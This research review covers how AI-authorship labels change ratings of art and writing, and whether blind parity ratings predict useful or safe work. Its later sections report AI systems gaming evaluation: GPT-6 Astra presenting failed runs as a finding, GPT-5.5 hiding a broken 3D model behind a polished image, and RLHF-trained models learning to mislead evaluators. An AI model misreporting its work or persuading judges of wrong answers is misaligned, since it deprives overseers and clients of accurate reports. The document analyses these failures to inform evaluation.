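In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) measured how labels affect ratings of pictures. They showed 149 people 30 pictures, all made by AI on the website Artbreeder. For each person, they randomly labeled about half the pictures "human-created" and the rest "AI-created". Each picture had each label for some viewers, so differences between the pictures can't explain a gap in ratings between the labels.

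People scored the pictures higher under the human label on all four questions, but by very different amounts. In the table, *d* is the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations:

| Question | Label effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| How much do you like it? | 0.17 |
| How beautiful is it? | 0.22 |
| How profound or meaningful is it? | 0.47 |
| How much money would it be worth? | 0.61 |

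If the scores follow bell curves, a score given under the human label would be higher than one given under the AI label about 55% of the time for liking and 67% of the time for worth, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. So the label's effect depends heavily on what the experimenter asks. A second experiment with 148 people produced the same main results.

*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. The first used much the same design as Bellaiche and colleagues' study, and again the label most affected how expensive and how skillfully made the pictures looked. More than 70% of the participants said they couldn't have told the human and AI images apart without the labels.

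In both designs, people see one label and then the other, which encourages them to compare. Horton and colleagues' second experiment avoided this by splitting 415 people into groups, with one group seeing only AI labels and another seeing no labels. The AI label still lowered ratings of skill and price, but it no longer had a significant effect on many other ratings, such as how complex or colourful the pictures were.

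Later experiments help explain the difference. People rated a painting with a human label more highly if they had just seen one with an AI label than if they had just seen another with a human label. Horton and colleagues replicated this with creativity ratings from 789 new participants. Part of the gap in a side-by-side test therefore arises because contrast with AI-labeled work raises the ratings of human-labeled work.

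The more realistic design depends on where people will see the label. A website that mixes labelled human and AI pictures would produce the contrast, but a magazine that discloses one AI-made cover might not. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), the form of the question also mattered. People preferred human art when they chose between two pictures, but a second experiment, which used a rating scale, gave a conflicting result.

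### Meaning suffers more than liking

De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the results of experiments like these. The AI label had a small effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour and shape, though only six studies measured this. It also had a small effect on liking, beauty and emotion (27 studies) and a moderate effect on meaning (26 studies). Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, explains that "meaning" here includes judgements of the artist's intentions and skill.

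This matches the order in Bellaiche and colleagues' results. It makes sense because a viewer can see whether she likes the colours but has to infer what the artist meant, and the label is relevant to that inference.

The effect also varied a lot between studies. It was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries, and stronger among older people. De Rooij thinks the age difference may point to a generational shift, and compares today's reactions to the early hostility to photography.

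Other evidence for an age difference is weak. Bellaiche and colleagues found no link between age and the label effect in their first experiment, and large experiments on writing have found no consistent link either. A meta-analysis that compares studies of older participants with studies of younger ones can also be misleading, because the studies may differ in other ways.

A picture's style doesn't reliably predict the size of the label effect either. In de Rooij's analysis, the label lowered ratings of meaning less for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract pictures, but it lowered ratings of emotion more. In Bellaiche and colleagues' first experiment, the label lowered ratings of both profundity and liking more for recognisable pictures. In their second experiment, style made no significant difference to the label effect.

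De Rooij also warns that many of the experiments present AI as an artist working alone, when artists normally use it as one of their materials. Participants may be reacting partly to the idea of a machine replacing artists, so the experiments could overstate how strongly people would react to a real artist who uses AI.

### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran the largest set of experiments on disclosure and writing. In March 2023, their paper *Art-ificial Intelligence* reported that disclosing AI had no meaningful effect on how people rated creative or descriptive writing. After more experiments, they reached the opposite conclusion in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026).

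The later paper covers 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that 27,491 people took part. In each experiment, participants read the same text but were told that either a person or an AI had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. With that average drop, a story that scores 5.0 out of 7 with a human label would score about 4.7 with an AI label.

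A gap that small is easy to miss, even in a large experiment. One of the 16, with 2,755 people, found a significant drop in how much readers enjoyed the writing but not in how they rated its creativity or quality.

In most of the experiments, Raj and colleagues tried to make the penalty shrink or grow, but nothing they changed did so reliably. They varied the writing, comparing poems with prose and stories about people with stories about animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry, and had others first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities.

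Several of these attempts seemed to have an effect in one experiment, but later experiments didn't find it. In one experiment, readers penalised AI less for stories about aliens, but the next experiment didn't confirm this. In another, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty worse, but two further experiments with similar changes found no such difference. Both effects were probably noise, which a single experiment would not have revealed.

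The penalty also applies to good human writing. Raj and colleagues took five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022 and showed them to 1,572 readers. The AI label lowered a story's appeal by 0.39 points, as did saying that a person had written the story using AI.

Readers seem to penalise writers who disclose that they used AI as heavily as if the AI had done everything. Pictures may be different, since Horton and colleagues found that people valued art by a person working with AI less than purely human art but more than purely AI art.

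The practical effect of a 6% penalty depends on how far apart the works' ratings are without labels. In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, the AI poems' lead without labels was larger than the label effect, so they would probably keep part of it with true labels. For the passages in Queneau's styles, true labels eliminated GPT-4's lead.

### Authenticity and effort

Raj and colleagues think the penalty arises because readers find AI writing less authentic. Their evidence comes from mediation analysis, which tests whether one measurement can account for the link between two others. Readers rated how authentic and how appealing the writing seemed, and the AI label lowered both scores. In every experiment that measured authenticity, the label had no significant negative effect on appeal among readers who gave similar authenticity scores.

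That consistency is impressive, but it doesn't prove that lost authenticity causes the lower ratings. Raj and colleagues could randomize only the labels, not how authentic the stories felt to readers, and readers who dislike a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic. Also, if "authentic" partly means "written by a person who meant it", then calling AI writing inauthentic comes close to repeating the label.

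In some of the experiments, other measurements explained the penalty about as well, including how much effort the writing seemed to take and how well its author seemed to understand human feelings. Bellaiche and colleagues also measured effort and found that it was linked to the size of the label effect on liking and beauty, but not on profundity or worth.

In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), the author label greatly changed how much effort readers saw in a story but had no reliable effect on how much they enjoyed it. Todasco and Cesare showed people one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, crediting it to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. Readers estimated that the story had taken J. Taylor 148 minutes and Claude 6 minutes. If effort were the main explanation, the label should have changed their enjoyment too.

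Readers who thought the story had taken longer enjoyed it more, including those who knew that Claude had written it. But enjoying a story may lead people to assume that more work went into it. An experimenter could check by giving readers the same AI story and telling them different things about how long the AI spent on it. Todasco and Cesare recommend a test of this kind.

### A null result from 254 readers

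Todasco and Cesare's experiment is also evidence against a large label effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, their readers gave the stories an average of 4.72 under the human label and 4.52 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment was too small to show that the penalty is zero, however. About 80 people saw each label, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly

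0.20 ± 0.44 points

and the true gap could be anything from a small advantage for the AI label to a penalty of 0.64 points. A penalty of 6.2%, the average in Raj and colleagues' experiments, would be 0.29 points here, well inside that range. If the true penalty were that size, an experiment like this one would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Finding it four times out of five would take about 370 people per label. So the two results are compatible, and both suggest that the average penalty for short fiction is small.

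The average may hide bigger differences between readers. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when they thought Claude had written it, while people with a high opinion showed no such difference. So the harm to a writer from the same label could range from large to none, depending on the audience.

About 14% of participants couldn't say who had written the story, although the author's name had appeared directly above it. Todasco and Cesare excluded them from the analysis, which is the right choice for measuring how a label affects people who notice it. A publisher who adds a small disclosure line should expect a weaker effect, because some readers will miss it.

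### Lower ratings, same price

Participants give up nothing by rating a story low, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people who mark down AI writing are also less willing to spend time or money on it. They showed 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half only that the story was representative of Brown's writing, so that these participants would assume it was his, and told the other half that ChatGPT wrote it.

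The story stopped in the middle, as a professor began replying to a student who had used AI for her homework. Participants could give up part of a fifty-cent bonus to read the ending. Each one named the most she would pay, and a computer then drew a price at random. If her limit was at least as high as the price, she paid that price and read on. Her limit didn't affect the price, so she had no reason to name less than the ending was worth to her. Participants also said how many minutes of dull typing they would do to read the ending.

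The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with authenticity among the ratings that fell most. But the two groups offered almost the same amount of money (about 18 cents on average) and work, and spent about the same time reading. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same under either label.

Abel and Johnson conclude that the bias in ratings may not carry over to what people will pay, but their figures support a more cautious conclusion. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict an offer only about 1.3 cents lower. Judging by the reported significance test, the experiment could rule out only drops larger than about 2.5 cents, so it would probably have missed the effect if the label had lowered offers by the predicted 1.3 cents.

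The experiment does rule out a large effect on spending, at least for people already halfway through a story. They may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it. Someone deciding whether to start an AI-written book might behave differently, as might someone choosing in front of friends.

The label may have changed how people read. Those who knew about ChatGPT were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a particular line. They also copied 19% more words in the one-minute typing task, so they don't seem to have been annoyed.

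### Favouring people or disliking AI

If people rate work labeled as human higher than work labeled as AI, they could be looking down on AI or being generous to other people. Bellaiche and colleagues call their result an anti-AI bias, but they acknowledge in a footnote that "pro-human bias" would fit just as well. All their pictures had labels, so they couldn't tell which label changed the scores.

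Experiments with an unlabelled group disagree about how labels change ratings. Haverals and Martin's results are nearly symmetrical, with a loss of 7.5 points for true labels and a gain of 6.2 for reversed ones. Horton and colleagues found that pictures with an AI label scored lower than unlabelled ones on skill and price, which looks like a penalty for AI. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the unlabelled stories had the lowest average, 4.37, though the differences were again small enough to be due to chance.

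An unlabelled work isn't a neutral baseline, because readers guess who made it. Suppose a reader would give a story 5 if she knew a person wrote it and 4 if she knew an AI did. If she assumes that an unlabelled story is 90% likely to be human, she might give it 4.9. The AI label then lowers her rating by 0.9 points and the human label raises it by only 0.1, so an experiment would seem to show a dislike of AI. A few years later, when half the stories she sees are written by AI, she might give the same unlabelled story 4.5. Each label would then move her rating by half a point, even though her feelings about human and AI authors haven't changed.

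The split between penalty and bonus will probably change as AI work becomes more common, and experimenters who want to interpret that split should ask the unlabelled group who they thought made the work. The total gap between the two labels doesn't depend on what the unlabelled group assumed.

Abel and Johnson's experiment compared ChatGPT with an acclaimed author, so respect for the author could explain some of the gap, as with Queneau's name. Prestige can't explain all of the penalty, because most of Raj and colleagues' experiments credited the human-labeled pieces only to "a participant in a prior study" and still found a penalty.

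### Outside the arts

Labels also affect how people judge work that isn't art. Haverals and Martin cite experiments in which people found the same news article less trustworthy when they thought a machine had written it, and found AI-written arguments less convincing once they knew the source. Chen and colleagues mention a similar effect on the credibility of news headlines. Bellaiche and colleagues describe a mild version of the brother's apology, an experiment in which readers trusted the sender of an email less after learning that AI had helped to draft it.

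*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people responded less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. Many of the experiments asked people whether they would accept a service from an AI or a human, so this average covers more than the effect of labelling a finished work as AI-made.

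Average resistance was 0.19 in healthcare and 0.18 in entertainment and lifestyle, though there were too few healthcare results to rule out chance. It was much stronger in legal and public safety settings, at 0.45. The difference between subjective tasks (0.26) and objective ones (0.19) was small and could be due to chance, although researchers often say that people mind AI more when a task is a matter of taste.

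Results vary widely around these averages. Zehnle and colleagues' figures imply that another similar experiment could plausibly find anything from a strong aversion to AI (1.2 standard deviations) to a strong preference for it (0.8). *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another large meta-analysis, also concludes that people prefer AI in some situations and avoid it in others. Where they avoid it, the average effect is 0.50.

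Zehnle and colleagues' results support two of the suspicions raised by the art experiments. Resistance was about twice as strong when each person saw both the AI and the human version (0.38) as when different people saw each (0.19). It was 0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and about zero when the alternative was an ordinary person.

Resistance seems to have weakened too. It was 0.42 in results from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in results from 2020 onwards. However, the newest studies in the analysis date from 2023, and the penalty Raj and colleagues found for creative writing persisted into mid-2024.

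Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that the effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, which would fit Abel and Johnson's finding about money. The evidence that they shrink is thin. Effects averaged 0.14 in results that measured what people did and 0.23 in the rest, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

### What the size says about prejudice

A label effect measures how much people's judgement of a work depends on who they think made it. Its size can't show whether they are wrong to consider the maker, because even a large effect isn't a mistake if the maker matters to the question they are answering.

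It is therefore more useful to look at questions where the maker clearly shouldn't matter, such as how colourful a picture is. De Rooij found that the AI label did affect judgements like this, which is hard to defend, but the effect was small. Horton and colleagues detected no such effect when people didn't compare the two labels directly. The biggest effects were on price, skill and meaning, where the maker is at least arguably relevant. For example, a person who says that a picture would sell for less as AI art may be right about the market.

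Abel and Johnson asked participants who said they would pay more for human writing to explain why, and 81% said that it was more meaningful, while 64% said that they cared about writers' livelihoods. Concern for livelihoods may be a good reason to buy a human author's book, but it has nothing to do with how good the story is. A reader who lets it lower her score for the writing is no longer rating only the writing.

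Beliefs about quality can't be the whole explanation either. In experiments that described the AI and the human as performing equally well, Zehnle and colleagues still found resistance of 0.23 standard deviations. That could be prejudice or a wish to deal with somebody who can explain a decision and answer for it.

*Where does the bias begin?*, a 2026 study of art ratings, found that the label effect shrinks when people are too busy to think. Viewers who were given a demanding mental task at the same time rated art with a human label 5.39 and art with an AI label 5.27, a tiny gap. It was about four times larger for viewers who could think about what they were seeing. This suggests that people mostly mark AI art down on reflection rather than by reflex. But reflection can also produce excuses, as it did when the AI judges praised and then dismissed the same Cockney passage.

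An average also doesn't show how many readers lowered their ratings. Raj and colleagues' 6.2% reduction could come from every reader taking off a little, or from one reader in ten taking off more than half while the rest ignore the label. The second pattern would look much more like prejudice, and it would matter more to a writer who was judged by one of those readers in a competition. To tell the two patterns apart, an experimenter would have to show each reader many works under both labels and report the label's effect for each one.

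## Whether blind parity predicts useful work

A magazine has to worry about how readers will react to an AI label, but a company that orders a budget spreadsheet mostly wants the totals to be right. Blind parity is useful to that company only if AI work that judges rate as highly as a professional's also does the job equally well.

### Professionals compare deliverables

The strongest evidence for trusting blind ratings comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals compared AI work with work by people in the same occupation, without being told which was which. The samples were things people are paid to make, such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files.

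GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations that earn the most in total wages, among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. Human graders judged a subset of 220.

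In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their rival test covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. That makes sense for tracking the newest models, but a broad sample is better for testing whether AI can do ordinary office work.

A more serious limitation is that every GDPval request comes with full context, whereas real clients forget to mention things. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on private information, specialised software or talking to other people.

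Each grader worked in the relevant occupation, read the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. A comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The ceiling argument doesn't apply because graders ranked the deliverables by quality rather than by how human they seemed.

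The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, so the professionals won slightly more than half.

Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. To see what that means, ignore ties and suppose that in each pair there is one deliverable that most professionals would prefer. If each grader independently picks it with probability *p*, two graders agree with probability

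p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which makes *p* about 0.82. A single grader would therefore go against the majority view nearly one time in five. Averaging many comparisons cancels out much of that disagreement, but it can't remove a mistake that most graders share.

The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If graders recognised AI work and marked it down, as people usually do when work is labelled as AI, the models' scores were slightly too low.

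### How bad the losses were

In a win rate, a report that narrowly loses on layout counts the same as one that recommends fraud. To measure how serious the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. In about 23% of the ratings, the experts preferred GPT-5's version, which is consistent with the level of disagreement between graders. They rated it acceptable but weaker in roughly half, bad and unfit for use in about 26%, and catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3%.

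GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Three percent of that is just under 2% of everything it produced.

However, this exercise covered only GPT-5's losses. A deliverable with a dangerous mistake that the first graders missed may well have won, in which case nobody looked at it again. The exercise also doesn't measure how often professionals make the same kind of mistake, which a company would need to know before switching from professionals to GPT-5.

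### What it costs to check

GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the experts did. But someone has to check the result, and Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what remains of the saving once an expert does so. Suppose she asks the model once, reviews its work, and does the job herself if the work isn't good enough. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is her time to review the work, w is the model's win rate and H is her time to do the job from scratch. On average R was 109 minutes and H was 404. For GPT-5, that comes to about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so she finishes only 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, she needs about 464 minutes and would have been better off ignoring it.

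By this formula, a model starts to save time when its win rate passes about 28%, well short of parity. A model at 50% saves her only about a fifth of her time. Parity isn't a natural threshold for usefulness, and it matters less than how long checking takes compared with doing the work.

The estimate assumes that 109 minutes of review is enough to tell good work from bad. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

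### Newer models at real work

The GDPval models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards".

The research group Epoch AI tested a similar idea on its own work that month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

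An earlier round shows how a very capable model can fall short. It covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It counts this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

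GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have seen a clear and rather interesting result. To catch the mistake, she would have had to ask why the runs had failed.

The sample is small, with only eleven tasks at one organisation, and other employers may be easier to please. But Epoch's staff seem willing to hand work over to AI. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step.

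### Would a client accept it?

A larger test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), measured how well AI agents do paid remote freelance work. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps.

Human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with one that a paid professional made for the same brief. The index counts a project as automated if they judge the AI's work to be at least as good, based on whether a paying client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators need to open the project files in the right professional software and inspect them as a client would to judge them properly.

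The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best score on the index |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Summer 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The latest figure, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects, comes from Anthropic's comparisons, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). In the same comparisons, the figure was 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

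In the autumn of 2025, the best model equalled or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval's comparisons, while the best agent did so on one freelance project in forty. GDPval's graders don't explain the whole gap. The freelance projects involved far more 3D modelling and video, and the systems tested weren't all the same. Many of the failures were also obvious. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post reported that 35.7% of failures on the index were incomplete or malformed deliverables, which any blind judge would have rejected too. The safer conclusion is that near-parity on one set of tasks is weak evidence about performance on another, even when both consist of real professional work.

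The evaluators are imagining a client's decision, so the index isn't a pure measure of outcomes either. No client paid for the AI's version or had to build anything from its floor plans.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) more directly compares ratings of ideas with the results of carrying them out. In an earlier blind study, experts had judged research ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human experts. To test whether the AI ideas also led to better research, Si and colleagues had 43 expert researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either a human or a model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects.

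Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ones led on effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they trailed by 4.13 to 4.78. That second difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

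Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI ideas went to weaker researchers, and Si and colleagues ruled out changes made during the projects as the explanation. Their explanation is that reviewers who see only a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the results.

The way the AI produced its ideas may have made that guess harder. The system in the earlier study generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. Such a ranking can be based only on how promising an idea looks on paper, so picking the winners from thousands of candidates tends to select proposals that impress readers, whether or not they would work when tested. The models used are now old, but the same thing could happen with any system that generates many candidates and keeps the most attractive.

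### Consultations with simulated patients

Ratings also diverge from objective measures in psychiatry. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in a virtual environment for psychiatric consultations. On subjective ratings, the best models beat the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 to 1.22), diagnostic rigour (3.14 to 2.54) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 to 2.96). The experts did better at interviewing and wrote slightly better notes.

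The humans scored far higher than the models on the five objective measures of clinical competence. The strongest specialised medical model trailed the trainees by 27 percentage points on average and the experts by 37.

Comparing the best of 12 models on a rating with the average expert favours the models a little, and eight experts is a small sample. But these limitations can't easily explain why models came out ahead on diagnostic rigour yet trailed the trainees so badly on competence. A diagnosis can seem rigorous because it includes alternatives and reasoning, even if the interview never drew out the facts needed to make it.

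### What a judge can see in an hour

All these gaps could arise because a judge can reward only what she notices in the time she has. If one of a report's 40 figures is wrong and she has time to check eight, she has a one-in-five chance of finding the error. But she will notice whether the report is fluent and tidy, and she may well take length as a sign of thoroughness.

GDPval's results fit this account. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, such as the stray black squares in over half of its PDFs. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to inspect its files before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The graders had good reason to penalize the squares, since a client would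 care about them too. But judges always catch formatting errors, so a developer who watches the win rate will fix those first.

A bathroom design on the Remote Labor Index shows the opposite case. The brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned room, which an architect would normally produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have been impressed, and somebody discovered the fake only by opening the model.

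The Center for AI Safety also measured what happens when the judge is less able to inspect the files. It built an AI judge and adjusted one threshold so that, on earlier models, the judge passed about as many projects as human evaluators did, roughly 3%. It then applied this judge to two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

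The AI judge was about right on the models used to set the threshold but overrated the new ones by a factor of two to three. The Center for AI Safety thinks this is because judging requires the same skill with professional software that the AI workers lack. If so, a judge that has been accurate so far may start to overrate models as soon as they improve at the things it can detect.

### Approval and correctness in training

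The problem can get worse if a developer trains a model on judges' ratings. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied RLHF on question-answering and programming tasks. Their models got better at winning approval but not correspondingly better at the tasks. They concluded that the imperfect reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

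A follow-up experiment used a perfect reward, which a model received only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward gave no credit for good explanations, so evaluators found the model's explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure.

This second result is a reason not to discard ratings altogether. A patient who doesn't believe a correct answer may not act on it, and an expert who can't follow a correct report has to redo the work. A model's accuracy when tested alone is therefore also an incomplete guide to its usefulness, because people need to be able to tell that its answers are right.

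These experiments used models that are now old, and developers have since changed how they train, but the worry remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and he doesn't measure it. The overgenerous AI judge is better evidence that work can still win approval without being good enough, though it doesn't show that training caused the problem. Stronger models may simply produce more work that is nearly good enough.

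### A 55% preference and a rare disaster

Suppose a company compares reports by an AI with reports by its analysts. Judges who don't know the origin prefer the AI's report 55% of the time. But 4% of the AI's reports and 1% of the analysts' contain a serious error. A sound report is worth 1 unit to the company, and a report with a serious error costs it 50. The expected values are

AI: 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 50 = −1.04

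Analyst: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

The company would lose money on the reports its judges prefer, and would do better with no report at all.

More careful judges would not solve this, because a preference rate doesn't measure how much damage an error does. Suppose the judges catch every serious error and always reject the report that contains it, but still prefer the AI's report in 55% of the pairs with no such error. Because serious errors are rare, the judges' overall preference for the AI falls only to about 53%. Each serious error makes the AI lose only one comparison, just as an ugly heading might.

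The calculation assumes that the AI's sound reports are worth no more than the analysts', but judges may prefer them because they are better. To make up for the extra errors, a sound AI report would have to be worth about 2.6 times as much as a sound analyst report. A 55% preference can't establish that, since judges might prefer a report that is only slightly clearer.

Checking changes the answer. Say that a check costs 0.2 units per report and catches 90% of serious errors, and the company discards any report that fails. Then

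AI: 0.96 − 0.2 − 0.004 × 50 = 0.56

Analyst: 0.99 − 0.2 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.74

A checked AI report is now worth slightly more than an unchecked one from an analyst (0.49). These figures exclude the cost of producing the reports. If the analyst's report costs hundreds of dollars and the AI's costs a few, the company might sensibly choose the AI and pay for the checks.

To make that decision, the company has to know the error rates, and it can't learn them from a small panel. If 4% of AI reports contain a serious error, a sample of twenty has a 44% chance of containing none. To tell a 4% rate from a 1% rate reliably, the company would need to check about 420 AI reports and 420 analyst reports. The checks would also have to be thorough, because missed errors would make both the AI and the analysts look safer than they are.

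### When a blind rating is enough

Sometimes the reader's reaction is the outcome that matters. A greetings card company wants verses that customers like, so if customers consistently prefer the AI's verses without labels, those verses are better for its purpose. A verse has no hidden faults that could cause damage later. But if the card will say that an AI wrote the verse, the company should test it with that label showing. A single reading also isn't always enough to judge by, since parents who choose a bedtime story after one reading may feel differently after the thirtieth.

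Blind ratings can also predict usefulness when expert judges can check the work fully. An editor can compare a simple bar chart with the ten numbers behind it in a minute or two. Her preference between two unlabelled charts is then a good guide to which one to publish, because she has little left to discover about them. She would need days to check a long report as thoroughly, and might find it quicker to write the report herself.

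The length of a job is a poor guide to which kind of work it is. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take an expert under two hours, but on the Remote Labor Index, their success didn't fall as tasks took people longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A buyer should instead compare how long a full check takes with the harm from the worst mistake a quick look would miss.

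Even ratings that are too generous can put systems in the right order. The Center for AI Safety's judge inflated the newest scores but still ranked the models almost as the human evaluators did (a rank correlation of 0.90). A developer could use such a judge to learn whether a new model is better than the previous one, but a client deciding whether to accept the floor plan still needs someone to open the file and check it.

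## Whether passing for human predicts safety

The best argument for treating resemblance to people as evidence of safety is that people already trust careful professionals with risky work, such as answering patients' questions about their medicines. If an AI system's answers were truly like a careful pharmacist's, the system should be no more dangerous than the pharmacist.

*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) calls a machine "behaviorally aligned" if it behaves indistinguishably from a human. Human behaviour includes moral behaviour, so such a machine would behave as morally as people do. A developer could build it without first settling what morality requires.

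Serious harm is so rare that a system can match a human very closely and still be much more dangerous. The total variation bound supports the argument that passing for human predicts safety, since it limits the difference in rates of harm as it does for any other score. But that limit can be large compared with the human's own rate. Suppose the pharmacist gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000. If the distance between her answers and the system's were 0.001, which no ordinary panel could detect, the system's rate could be as high as 11 in 10,000.

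It also matters what kind of person the system resembles. A system that answers like a reckless pharmacist could still pass for human, because the judge decides only whether a person wrote the answer, not whether that person was careful.

### A hundred clean answers

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a system's answers is seriously harmful, and an evaluator checks 100 answers chosen at random. The chance that none of them is harmful is

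0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so nine times out of ten she finds nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, she would need to check about 3,000. If the system then answers a million questions, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers.

The table shows how little a clean result proves. The last column gives the highest rate of harm that she can't rule out with 95% confidence after finding nothing:

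| Answers checked | Chance of finding nothing | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 30 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures assume that she recognises every harmful answer. If she recognises only half of them, she needs about 6,000 answers instead of 3,000. Judges in a blind test may recognise even fewer, because they are trying to decide which answer is better or which one a machine wrote, and a clear, friendly paragraph can contain a dangerous dose.

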